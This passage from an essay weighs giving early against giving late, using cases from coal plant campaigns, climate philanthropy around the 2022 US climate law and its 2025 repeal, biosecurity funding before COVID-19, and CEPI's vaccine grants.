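The Sierra Club was also ready for the money, because it could expand a team that had spent nine years fighting coal companies. ClimateWorks had no such team when it started, although it had nearly six times as much to spend each year.

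Waiting let Bloomberg learn from 153 cancelled plants before he gave anything. But he could wait only because other people had paid for the campaign's early years.

Those early donors may have achieved more for their money. Drake and York estimate that the retirements they studied, whatever their cause, cut emissions by 104 to 178 million tonnes a year. If even half of the 150 proposed plants would otherwise have opened and run as planned, they would have emitted more than that each year, and for decades longer than the old plants would have kept running. How much the campaign contributed is uncertain in both cases. But Paul Patterson, a utilities analyst, told Storrow that the retirements owed much to cheap gas, while he also called environmentalists formidable opponents of new plants.

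The count of coal plant retirements rose by roughly 37 a year between July 2011 and April 2015, but by about 16 a year between June 2019 and late 2025, after Bloomberg had pledged $500 million to Beyond Carbon. Beyond Carbon paid for much besides closing coal plants, so the two periods' costs are not directly comparable. Still, Grunwald reports that the work has become harder because the plants that were easiest to argue against have already closed and utilities expect data centres to need much more power. A donor who waited until 2025 for better evidence would have had about 140 plants left to try to close, and would have faced a federal government determined to keep them open.

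## The growth of climate giving and the US policy reversal of 2025

Bloomberg's $500 million pledge in 2019 came early in a surge of climate giving. Foundations more than tripled their climate grants over the next five years. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in US history, and in 2025 a new Congress and president undid much of it.

### Two ways of counting the money

ClimateWorks has tracked climate giving since 2020 and publishes two totals, one of which covers only foundations. Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *Funding trends 2024*, put the foundation total at $1.7 billion for 2019 (other estimates for that year range from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion). Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put it at $6 billion for 2024.

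The other total, which adds gifts from individuals, is much larger. It is also less certain, partly because countries differ in what they require donors to report. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) gives a range of $11.7–18.4 billion for 2024. The table also includes a rough estimate for 2020 from Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (2021), a Founders Pledge report.

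| Year | Foundations only | Foundations and individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About $0.2 billion (ClimateWorks' initial partners) | – |
| 2019 | $1.7 billion | – |
| 2020 | $2.3 billion | $5–10 billion |
| 2021 | $3.4 billion | – |
| 2022 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2023 | $4.8 billion | $9.3–15.8 billion |
| 2024 | $6.0 billion | $11.7–18.4 billion |

Comparing the two columns would be badly misleading. Foundation grants grew about three and a half times from 2019 to 2024, but comparing the $1.7 billion for 2019 with the larger total for 2024 would suggest that giving grew seven- to elevenfold. The 2008 figure leaves out other funders, so growth since then looks larger than it was.

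Early estimates of giving can also be misleading. In November 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) reported that climate giving had stagnated. A year later, ClimateWorks put foundation grants for 2022 at $4.2 billion, 24% more than in 2021. Either the first estimate missed many grants or the stagnation was among individual donors.

ClimateWorks reports that climate mitigation received 2.1% of the world's charitable giving in 2024, the first time it had passed 2%. That share is probably based on the top of the range, which would be 1.3% to 2.1% of world giving if the 2024 total was similar to 2023's, about $885 billion.

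### What drew donors in

Public attention to climate change jumped between about 2018 and 2022. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another Founders Pledge report, attributes the jump to several events close together. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015. In 2018, a UN scientific panel warned of the consequences of warming beyond 1.5°C, and Greta Thunberg's protest in Sweden grew into a global youth movement. Joe Biden made climate policy central to his 2020 presidential campaign.

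In September 2018, at a summit in San Francisco, 29 philanthropists pledged up to $4 billion over five years, according to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning donors. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged to spend $10 billion by 2030 through his Bezos Earth Fund. *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires and Major Foundations* (2022) attributes the growth in foundation giving in 2021 to Bezos and a few other very large donors.

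The older funders deserve some of the credit for the growth in climate giving, but public alarm again makes it hard to say how much. They did not cause the UN panel's warning or Thunberg's protest, and foundation giving grew faster after both, by about 29% a year between 2019 and 2024, compared with at most about 21% a year between 2008 and 2019.

They more plausibly made it easier for newcomers to give. Six foundations backed the Climate Leadership Initiative, a free advice service for wealthy donors that grew out of ClimateWorks. Its president, Jennifer Kitt, says in the Hewlett Foundation's *How Climate Leadership Initiative is accelerating climate philanthropy* that her staff help families set goals and choose a first group of organisations to fund. She also thinks that growth led to more growth, because climate groups that used to plan in steps of $5 million or $10 million began to propose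 much larger projects.

Connie Ballmer, who gives with her husband Steve, the former head of Microsoft, said she was surprised at how many joint funds already existed when they started. Thanks to earlier donors, she said, "it's not hard to get going". Her remark is weak evidence because ClimateWorks chose to print it in its own report. But the earlier funders' work would have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small share of the later increase in giving. A tenth of the increase in foundation giving between 2019 and 2024 is $430 million a year, about twice what ClimateWorks' initial partners were giving in 2008. The benefit is smaller if the new donors would otherwise have given the money to other good causes.

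### Why an average gap lost value

Founders Pledge argued in its 2021 guide that donors needed to be choosier because of the surge in climate funding. Ackva and colleagues thought the typical unfunded climate project was probably a worse use of money than it had been a couple of years earlier. Another donor might fill the same gap a week later, and even if nobody else would, the work might add little. For example, a group could spend a grant on becoming "the 1001st voice making the same argument" in a policy debate.

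Ackva and colleagues also argued that new donors had spread their money unevenly. Wind and solar power, forests and building public support attracted most of the attention, while advanced nuclear power, carbon capture, heavy industry and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air attracted little. They thought many donors avoided nuclear power because it clashed with the environmental movement's traditions, a reason unrelated to how well it works. If donors ignore a technology for a bad reason, the best projects in it may still need money long after the rest of the field has become crowded.

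The argument's weak point is that donors sometimes have good reasons to avoid a technology, such as high costs or a long record of delays, and an outsider can't easily tell good reasons from bad ones. Founders Pledge also runs a climate fund that specialises in overlooked projects, so it benefits when donors accept its reasoning.

### Industry, methane and carbon removal

ClimateWorks' later data show that industry remained overlooked. Industry produces more than a third of greenhouse gas emissions, mostly from making a few materials such as steel and cement. Foundation funding to cut those emissions nearly tripled, from $45 million in 2019 to $130 million in 2023, but climate philanthropy as a whole grew at almost the same rate, so industry's share stayed below 3%. The share had dipped to under 2% in 2021. A donor who chose industry that year because it was neglected would have seen other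 funders start to catch up, but only enough to return the share to about its 2019 level by 2023.

Grants to cut methane and similar pollutants, by contrast, grew faster than grants in any other sector ClimateWorks tracks. More than 20 philanthropies set up the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with $223 million. Governments had just announced a global pledge to cut methane, which gave donors an obvious reason to act together. In 2023, funders pledged another $450 million over three years for this work.

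Carbon removal is the best case for judging what an early grant could do. After Biden won the 2020 election, Founders Pledge gave $400,000 to Carbon180, a small group that lobbied for public spending on removal. Carbon180 recommended that the Department of Energy aim to cut the cost of removal to $100 a ton and that Congress spend much more. The department adopted the target, and the infrastructure law of 2021 included $3.5 billion for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

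If the grant deserves 1% of the credit for that money, it brought in $35 million of public spending, or almost $90 for each dollar given. The true share could be far smaller, because Carbon180 had other donors and other groups wanted the same thing. Public spending also removes carbon only if the projects go ahead, and the government has since cancelled many energy projects, including some that Congress had already funded.

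By then carbon removal was no longer so short of money. Foundations gave it $830 million between 2019 and 2023, compared with $660 million for transport and $390 million for industry. The 2021 guide was therefore unreliable for a donor choosing among those three areas in 2024. An area can stop being neglected within a few years, so donors who choose areas because they are neglected need to keep checking that they still are.

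### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies for clean energy. Cap and trade had failed in 2010 because it could not get 60 votes in the Senate. The new law dealt with taxes and spending, so Democrats, who had a majority for just two years, could pass it through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority.

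A campaign that started from scratch in 2021 would have had little time to work out a policy and find allies before the law passed. Ackva and colleagues credit the law to years of work by advocates who had built a coalition around the idea that the future economy would have to emit less carbon. *Energizing America*, a 2020 report, had also set out a plan for a large increase in federal energy research, and Founders Pledge regards it as a blueprint for the expansion that followed.

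Once the policy window had opened, there was less for new donations to fund. After its first grants to Carbon180 and the Clean Air Task Force, another policy group, Founders Pledge looked for similar opportunities in Washington. It concluded that the field was becoming crowded and that the most important organisations had enough money for short-term work, so it turned to Europe and fast-growing economies instead.

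The chance to pass the law also depended on events that donors did not control. The pandemic had made Congress more willing to spend, and politicians in both parties wanted to compete with Chinese industry. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how likely the law would have been to pass without philanthropy. The early work probably influenced the law's contents more than it influenced whether Democrats won the elections that made the law possible.

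Some of the money that helped pass the law may also have made it less effective, by strengthening large environmental groups that later opposed permit reform. New wind farms, solar plants and power lines often wait years for permits. Senators proposed deals to speed up approvals, but the groups opposed them because they would also have made some fossil fuel projects easier to build. Founders Pledge estimates that a broad reform of permits could avoid 2.8 billion tonnes of emissions by 2035, about 75% of the law's near-term effect in the United States. If that is roughly right, the groups blocked one of the most useful next steps.

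### The repeal of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. In July, Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act through reconciliation, the procedure Democrats had used. The act phased out most tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars but kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and some manufacturing. Ackva and colleagues estimate that about half of federal climate policy and funding disappeared during the year, which still left more in place than in early 2021.

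Supporters of the 2022 law had expected local interests to protect it, because most of the money was going to states that voted Republican and their representatives would want to defend the factories and jobs. But Republican members mostly asked for other things, and many of the companies that profited from the credits did little to defend them. The law had given people a reason to defend it but had not organised them to do so.

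The credits that survived were largely for technologies that climate donors had neglected. Nuclear and geothermal power had support in both parties, and the administration also wanted them to help meet the electricity demands of AI data centres. This fits the 2021 argument for overlooked technologies, although wind and solar power are now cheap enough to keep growing without the credits, so their supporters had already achieved much of what the subsidies were meant to do.

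The value of an additional donation is hard to judge once a cause attracts attention, as nuclear power has. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a group of governments and companies has committed to tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, and the World Bank has changed its policy on nuclear power. A grant is now more likely to change policy, but another funder is also more likely to make the same grant. Ackva and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is larger, and that a donor has to estimate both.

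Republicans also went further than most donors expected. The administration cut staff at the Department of Energy and cancelled spending that Congress had approved. Meanwhile, Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of advocacy for energy innovation, closed its policy team in March 2025.

### How donors responded

In the week Trump returned to office, Founders Pledge published its advice for the new period, *All In* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It first looked at what other donors and environmental groups were planning. Many were repeating their response to Trump's first election, which was to sue the federal government and move money to state campaigns. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), for example, had filed more than 90 lawsuits in his first term and won 92% of those decided by 2019.

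Ackva and colleagues expected additional donations for lawsuits to achieve less this time. Donors were already paying for many lawsuits, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision had weakened the agencies whose rules the lawyers would later want to defend. State campaigns also looked less attractive than in 2017, because states had already passed many of the easier policies and there was now far more federal policy to protect.

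They then used a model to compare federal policies. It combined estimates of how much a policy would change global emissions, how likely the policy was to change, how much advocates could affect the outcome, and how much a further grant would add to existing efforts. Programmes to develop new technology ranked highest, including the Loan Programs Office, a part of the Department of Energy that can lend about $400 billion to get new technologies into commercial use.

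The model's estimates were very uncertain. In one scenario in which the office lends $300 billion, the high estimate of the effect on emissions is about 35 times the low one. The study assumed that federal agencies would keep working and that Congress would control spending. Founders Pledge later acknowledged that both assumptions had failed within weeks, and it held back some larger grants as a result.

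The study's other main recommendation was to fund conservative groups that support clean energy. These groups received about $30 million a year, compared with more than $300 million for left-leaning climate groups. With Republicans in control, a conservative group could talk to legislators who would not meet the Sierra Club. Founders Pledge had started funding such groups on a large scale in 2023, when both parties looked about equally likely to win the next election. It had warned in 2021 of a political reversal but concentrated at first on technology, and it admits that it was slow to follow its own advice.

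Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) reports that the organisation's climate fund gave away $38.8 million in 2025, more than in all its previous years combined. Less than a month after Breakthrough Energy closed its policy team, the fund gave $3.5 million to start a new organisation, the Innovation Initiative, with some of the former staff. It also spent $1 million helping eight conservative groups campaign for the Loan Programs Office.

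Congress kept the office and gave it a new lending programme with $1 billion in funding. Founders Pledge counts this as a success for its grant. However, Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had praised the office, so it might have survived without the grant.

Much less is known about the rest of the field. Evard (2025), in *Climate Philanthropy Under Pressure*, points out that US foundations' tax records become public one to two years late, so nobody could yet measure how their grants had changed. The detailed figures in ClimateWorks' 2026 report also stop at 2024, but its early surveys and interviews suggest that giving held steady or rose in 2025. If so, Breakthrough Energy's exit was not part of a general retreat.

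Donors also kept giving mainly to the United States and Europe, which received more than 60% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region between 2019 and 2023. Their share rose to more than 70% in 2024, even as the total grew. Founders Pledge expects the two to produce at most 15% of this century's emissions. The money may still have been well spent, because technology developed in rich countries can cut emissions everywhere. Menon gives several reasons why less money goes elsewhere, including that donors know of few organisations to fund there and doubt how much money those organisations could absorb.

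### Whether late money became valuable again

When governments cut climate spending, the gap is usually far too large for philanthropy to fill, although a donor might expect gifts to be worth more after a cut. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that public climate finance from rich countries to poorer ones fell from $109.9 billion in 2023 to $106.2 billion in 2024, its first recorded fall. The $3.7 billion drop equals more than 60% of what foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024. Nancy Lindborg, president of the Packard Foundation, sees no possibility of philanthropy replacing lost development aid.

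Donors can cover a few small, well-defined costs. When the United States began leaving the Paris Agreement again in 2025, Bloomberg Philanthropies promised to pay the missing American contribution to the UN climate body, as it had in 2017. Such a gift keeps an institution running but may also make it easier for a government to stop paying.

The case is stronger for grants that protect public programmes. There was much more climate policy to defend in 2025 than in 2017, and Breakthrough Energy's exit left work that no other large funder was ready to take over. The $3.5 million for its former staff therefore probably replaced little money that others would have given. It also came while Congress was deciding what to cut.

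But the politics had become harder. Ackva and colleagues estimate that a donor should discount the expected value of work on existing federal innovation programmes by 32% because Congress may cut their budgets. They discount it by another 30% for the loss of government staff and 30% for the chance that the administration cancels funding without Congress. If the three risks are independent, a grant keeps 0.68 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about a third, of its value. A further dollar would then have to be about three times as useful in other respects to make up for the worse politics. The loss is smaller if the risks tend to occur together, which seems likely when they come from the same administration.

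These estimates do not show whether the average climate grant was worth more in 2025 than in 2021. Some grants almost certainly were, especially where a funder had left suddenly and a trained team was about to break up. But one such team existed because Breakthrough Energy had funded its work since 2017. The conservative groups that defended the Loan Programs Office also depended on earlier donors, since most of these groups did not exist in 2016. Late donations could rescue or expand these organisations within weeks, but could not have created them that quickly.

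Founders Pledge could act quickly because it had cash available and staff who already knew the field. It aims to spend donations within about a year, yet it ended 2025 with $50.5 million on hand after receiving $55 million during the year. A donor who had saved everything since 2021 would have had more to spend in the emergency, but would have missed the chance to influence the 2022 law and had fewer organisations to support when the repeal came.

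## Biosecurity funders before COVID-19

By 2025 climate donors could choose among hundreds of organisations. Donors to pandemic preparedness had built far fewer by the time COVID-19 spread worldwide in early 2020. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the most prominent such groups in the United States, owed much of its growth to the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

### The Sloan Foundation's ten years

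The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began giving to biosecurity in 2000, when the US government was not organised to deal with biological threats. The foundation reports that it spent $44.1 million on the programme by 2010. That was about 6% of its giving, which came to roughly $75 million a year.

Sloan supported the Center for Health Security when it was still part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Sloan also paid for Interpol to train police forces in preventing bioterrorism, and for the Fink report on which biology experiments could be dangerous and what responsibility scientists had for them. Paula Olsiewski, who ran the programme, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that Sloan's work was part of the reason the US government issued guidance on tracking sales of dangerous DNA.

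Federal spending on biodefence rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010. Sloan claims some of the credit, but the anthrax letters of 2001 are a much more likely cause, since Sloan had started giving only about a year earlier. Its grants may still have influenced how officials used the new money, because the Center was already running when the government suddenly wanted advice. Open Philanthropy later judged that the Center had strongly influenced policy in those years.

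Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years, and it ended the biosecurity programme on schedule in 2010. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations also left the field. Olsiewski told GiveWell that people stop pressing politicians to act when several years pass without a major attack. Health experts call this pattern *panic and neglect*, in which money for outbreaks surges during a crisis and dwindles afterwards.

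Few funders replaced Sloan. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, a short review based on interviews from 2013, found only one foundation with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. Skoll spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011, a third of Sloan's annual average. The Rockefeller Foundation's $21 million programme on disease surveillance ended that same year.

The federal government, by contrast, spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than a tenth of that went to programmes solely for biosecurity. The review therefore predicted that a new donor would do the most good through research and advocacy, which could influence how the government spent its much larger budget.

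### Open Philanthropy and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Former senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. NTI raised money from foundations for its own projects. For example, Skoll, Gates and Rockefeller supported an effort NTI led to connect regional networks that watch for disease outbreaks.

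Open Philanthropy began its biosecurity work in 2015 and soon became the main private funder. The table shows its largest known commitments before the pandemic.

| Date | Recipient | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million over three years |
| February 2017 and July 2018 | NTI, for an index of countries' preparedness | $4 million in two grants |
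| January 2019 | Sherlock Biosciences, a diagnostics company | Up to $17.5 million over five years, plus an investment |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $19.5 million over three years |

Open Philanthropy later updated the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant to $20.2 million. At the original figure, the commitments in the table total $57 million, which is consistent with an informal estimate that all of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants before February 2020 came to less than $100 million. The estimate may leave out the Sherlock grant, because Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences* lists it under scientific research. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now reports a total of more than $260 million, so most of the money probably came after the pandemic began.

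If the recipients spent each grant evenly over its term, they had used only about $26 million of the $57 million by February 2020.

The 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins was worth about $5.3 million a year, but it raised the Center's annual budget by only about half that much, from $5.3 million to about $8 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the difference arose because about $1.3 million a year replaced money the Center had lost by leaving Pittsburgh, and another $1.5 million a year let its staff turn down projects they considered less important.

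Those projects had helped to cover the Center's costs, since it relied heavily on government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy thought this reliance had made the Center less independent and reduced its influence in recent years. Open Philanthropy's money therefore paid for experts who could criticise the government freely, which the government was unlikely to fund.

### How little other donors gave

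Effective altruists often discussed pandemics before 2020 and recommended careers in preventing them. But apart from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation it advised, they gave very little to this work. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from individuals and makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. By December 2020 it had made five grants worth $114,000 for work on pandemics, and had given about 19 times as much to work on AI.

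Records from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, show the same pattern. Only two of the 100 organisations that received the most from its members specialised in biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center received $257,000 from 17 donors, and a biotechnology company received $250,000 from one. Together they received less than 0.5% of the top 100's total, even though the records include some donations made after the pandemic began.

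Small donors may have had a good reason not to give to biosecurity. A researcher who worked on laboratory safety from 2017 recalled that nearly everyone important in the field already had enough money, and that the field was short of people. If that is right, a small gift to an established group would mostly have displaced money from Open Philanthropy. But the field depended on one funder's judgement, much as the campaign for a US climate law had depended on nine foundations with the same plan. Independent donors could have funded projects that Open Philanthropy had overlooked or rejected.

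### What was in place when COVID-19 struck

The early money had kept a group of experts together. Officials and reporters turned to the Johns Hopkins Center's staff during the pandemic, and some of its former employees had already gone to work in the US government. Open Philanthropy had also paid for the Center to hire communications staff and run a fellowship for people starting careers in biosecurity.

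The Center's best-known project from this period is Event 201, a pandemic exercise that it held in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy paid for it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, 15 leaders from business, government and public health spent three and a half hours responding to an imaginary outbreak of a new coronavirus, with staged news broadcasts and staff briefings. The players included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA.

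About ten weeks later, China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The organisers had chosen a realistic threat, but ten weeks was too short for governments and companies to act on the exercise's lessons. The Center had run similar exercises since the early 2000s, including one in 2005 about a smallpox attack, so officials had already heard the general warning.

Diagnostics were less far along. Sherlock Biosciences was developing virus tests that people could use at home, in hospitals and in the field, but it was only a year into a five-year grant when the pandemic began. During the pandemic, Sherlock announced that Open Philanthropy would pay out $7.5 million of the grant early to speed up an at-home COVID-19 test. Open Philanthropy also invested $2 million in another company, Binx, to run Sherlock's test on a portable device. Because of the earlier grant, Open Philanthropy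 already knew a team it could ask to work faster, but the grant had not produced a home test in time for the first wave.

Training takes even longer. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center $1.86 million to train four doctoral and four master's students in biological risks. The doctoral students each had four years of funding, so they would finish in about 2024.

### The index that ranked the United States first

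The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. NTI hoped the index would make governments more accountable and help them and development banks decide which gaps to fund first. When it was published in October 2019, the United States scored highest, with 83.5 out of 100, and the average was 40.2.

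On 26 February 2020, President Trump mentioned the ranking at a press conference on the new virus. He said that the country was "rated number one for being prepared" and, later, that "we are totally prepared" (White House, 2020). PolitiFact noted that he had cited the ranking accurately, but that the same study had found no country fully prepared. The United States went on to report more cases and deaths than any other country.

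The partners replied that coming first did not mean being ready. The GHS Index's April 2020 statement, *The U.S. and COVID-19*, points out that the United States had ranked 175th for access to health care and had scored zero for public confidence in government. A later article on its website adds that some of the country's strengths existed only on paper. For example, the government had not properly refilled its stockpile of protective equipment after the 2009 flu pandemic. American laboratories were able to develop their own COVID-19 tests, but federal rules prevented them until 29 February 2020.

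Researchers have since checked whether the scores predicted how countries would fare. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, of which 12 looked at death rates. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer, and three found no link. (One study counts twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.)

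Some of this may come from how countries count infections, since those with good laboratories find more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for unreported infections and differences in income, and estimates that each 10% increase in a country's score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days. The results also depend on the period studied. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared major EU countries and the United Kingdom, and found that those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic but lower ones by July 2021.

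Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the problem of unreported cases by measuring excess deaths, those above the number expected from earlier years. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. A high score may therefore show mainly that a country is rich. They also used the index's 2021 edition, so some scores may reflect what governments did after the pandemic began.

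The index may have done some harm if it made American leaders more complacent. That is hard to establish, because Trump was already playing down the virus and might have found reassurance elsewhere. The index accounted for only about 7% of the $57 million, so its failure is weak evidence against the rest of the spending.

A bigger problem for the funders is that there is no clear evidence their other grants improved the US response. Some officials knew the stockpile was short and asked for money to refill it, but the government ignored them. Better research would not have helped much if leaders were ignoring warnings from their own staff. The response might have been even worse without the experts Sloan and Open Philanthropy had supported, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

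### Too little money or the wrong purchases

The funding may have been too small and too late. Open Philanthropy's largest recipients had spent about $26 million by February 2020, less than half of one per cent of federal biosecurity spending in 2012 alone. On this view, donors should have given more, and several years sooner.

The argument is strongest for training and diagnostics. Four-year doctoral places that began in 2015 would have produced new experts by 2019, when the field was short of people. Extra funding in 2019 would have come too late to train them. Sherlock might also have had a home test ready if it had started a few years earlier and the technology had been far enough along.

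The case for giving more before COVID-19 is less convincing for policy research. The federal government was spending billions of dollars a year on biosecurity and still ran short of protective equipment and tests. A few tens of millions more for reports and exercises would probably not have prevented those shortages.

Donors may instead have funded the wrong things. About 70% of the $57 million was for the Johns Hopkins Center and the index, whose value depended largely on officials acting on advice. Stockpiled masks would have protected nurses regardless of the president's views on the virus. Even Sherlock's tests depended partly on the government, because regulators had to authorise them.

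This criticism is easy to make in hindsight. Open Philanthropy was more worried about pandemics far worse than COVID-19, so COVID-19 was not a full test of its grants. But the Johns Hopkins Center planned to spend only a third of its funding and staff time on those extreme risks. Open Philanthropy also argued that smaller outbreaks required the same systems for detecting outbreaks and distributing medicines, so it is fair to ask whether the Center's other work helped against COVID-19.

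If donors chose the wrong projects, giving earlier would only have bought more of them. Donors needed to learn what would fail in a pandemic, but those who waited for COVID-19 to reveal the gaps would have been too late to fill them. They could have learned a good deal from smaller outbreaks while they still had time to act. For example, the 2009 flu pandemic drained the stockpile, and a donor who studied that pandemic could have found the gap ten years before COVID-19.

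Policy groups may need funding on a different schedule from training and technology. The Johns Hopkins Center seems to have had the most influence after the 2001 attacks, when officials wanted its help, and less when they lost interest. A donor could reasonably keep such a group going at a modest size between crises and save some money to expand it when there is a chance to change policy. The Center survived after Sloan left, but its reliance on government contracts seems to have made it somewhat less independent.

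## Paying for vaccine research before an outbreak

COVID-19 vaccines are probably the most common example of why donors should give before a crisis. Regulators approved the first ones within 326 days of scientists sequencing the virus, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. Developers could work that fast because governments, investors and charities had spent years funding research on related viruses and new kinds of vaccine. Charities supplied only a small part of that money, and several of the projects they helped fund failed.

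### Why companies hold back

Vaccine trials become larger and more expensive at each phase, so companies usually wait for strong early results before they pay for the later ones, as *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains. With a common disease, a company knows there will be patients to study and customers afterwards. But an outbreak can end before the final trial starts, which leaves the company with a vaccine it can neither test nor sell. The people most at risk may also be too poor to pay much for it.

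The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 killed more than 11,300 people before anyone had developed an effective vaccine, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Global coalition aims to outpace epidemics with new vaccines*.

### How Ebola led to CEPI

Four expert reports on the epidemic called for a new way of getting such vaccines developed. In response, the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the British medical research charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). It pools money from governments and foundations and pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, said the response to Ebola had come "too late", according to the World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017).

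CEPI launched on 18 January 2017 with $460 million in pledges (CEPI 2017). Norway planned to give about $120 million over five years and Japan $125 million, while Germany started with about $11 million. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $100 million over five years, together a little over 40% of the total.

CEPI planned to develop two vaccines against each of Lassa fever, Nipah virus and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. It would take them through early trials and stockpile doses, so that a final trial could start as soon as an outbreak did. It would also fund *platforms*, vaccine-making methods that developers can adapt to a new virus by swapping in its genetic or protein sequence.

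Belgium, Australia and Canada joined CEPI within a year and brought its budget to $625 million, Devex reported. The foundations' donations seem to have helped attract this government money, though Ebola had alarmed governments too. Fundraising then slowed. CEPI had hoped to raise $1 billion by the end of 2017 but had raised only about $750 million when COVID-19 appeared in January 2020.

### What scientists had ready by January 2020

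Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike in its shape before fusion. Scientists learned this from a different virus, RSV, after a failed vaccine in 1966 led them to study its surface protein. In 2016 they worked out the pre-fusion shape of a human coronavirus spike.

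The spike tends to lose that shape when scientists make it on its own. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a stiff amino acid, kept it in shape. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes how the change worked in the spikes of MERS and related coronaviruses. The NIH team had chosen MERS as a model for the whole family, according to Corbett, Edwards and Leist (2020) in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*. When China released the new virus's genome in January 2020, the NIH and the American company Moderna already had a design and could start manufacturing at once.

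Moderna's platform used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make a viral protein, such as the coronavirus spike, so the manufacturer only has to change the instructions for each new virus. Scientists first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005 researchers found a way to alter mRNA so that it no longer set off severe inflammation. The first human trial began in 2013 and tested a rabies vaccine from the German company CureVac.

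The Gates Foundation was an early supporter of Moderna. In January 2016 (Science & Enterprise, *Gates Funding RNA Treatment for HIV Infection*, 2016), it granted the company up to $20 million for HIV antibodies made with mRNA. Moderna said that follow-on projects could bring the total to $100 million. Eight months later the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies, awarded Moderna $8 million for a vaccine against Zika, which was then spreading through the Americas. Options could raise the award to $125 million (Moderna, 2016). As with Ebola and CEPI, funding prompted by alarm about one outbreak went to tools that scientists used in the next.

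CEPI also had contracts in place. In April 2018 it agreed to pay the American company Inovio up to $56 million for vaccines against MERS and Lassa fever. In January 2019 it promised the University of Queensland up to $10.6 million for a platform that clamps viral proteins into shape.

### The first awards

On the evening of 20 January 2020, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, emailed CEPI asking for money to make a first batch of vaccine. CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, said yes seven minutes later. This is CEPI's own account, in Gavi's *Pandemic speed* (2025), and it puts the grant at just under $1 million. BioSpace reports $900,000.

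Three days later, when the world had 581 confirmed cases, CEPI (2020) announced awards to Moderna, Inovio and Queensland. Inovio received $9 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Inovio, Moderna score CEPI funding for vaccine work against deadly coronavirus*. CEPI added CureVac on 31 January. It aimed to get from a genetic sequence to a human trial in 16 weeks. Moderna took nine, starting its trial on 16 March.

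CEPI then backed many more vaccines, including those from Novavax and the University of Oxford. In all it spent more than $1.5 billion on 14 vaccines, using money raised mostly after the pandemic began. It still funds several vaccines at once. In June 2026 it committed about $60 million to three vaccines against a strain of Ebola, including one from Moderna, according to ASCP's *CEPI To Donate Around $60M To Moderna, Others To Develop Ebola Bundibugyo* (2026).

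### How much credit donors deserve

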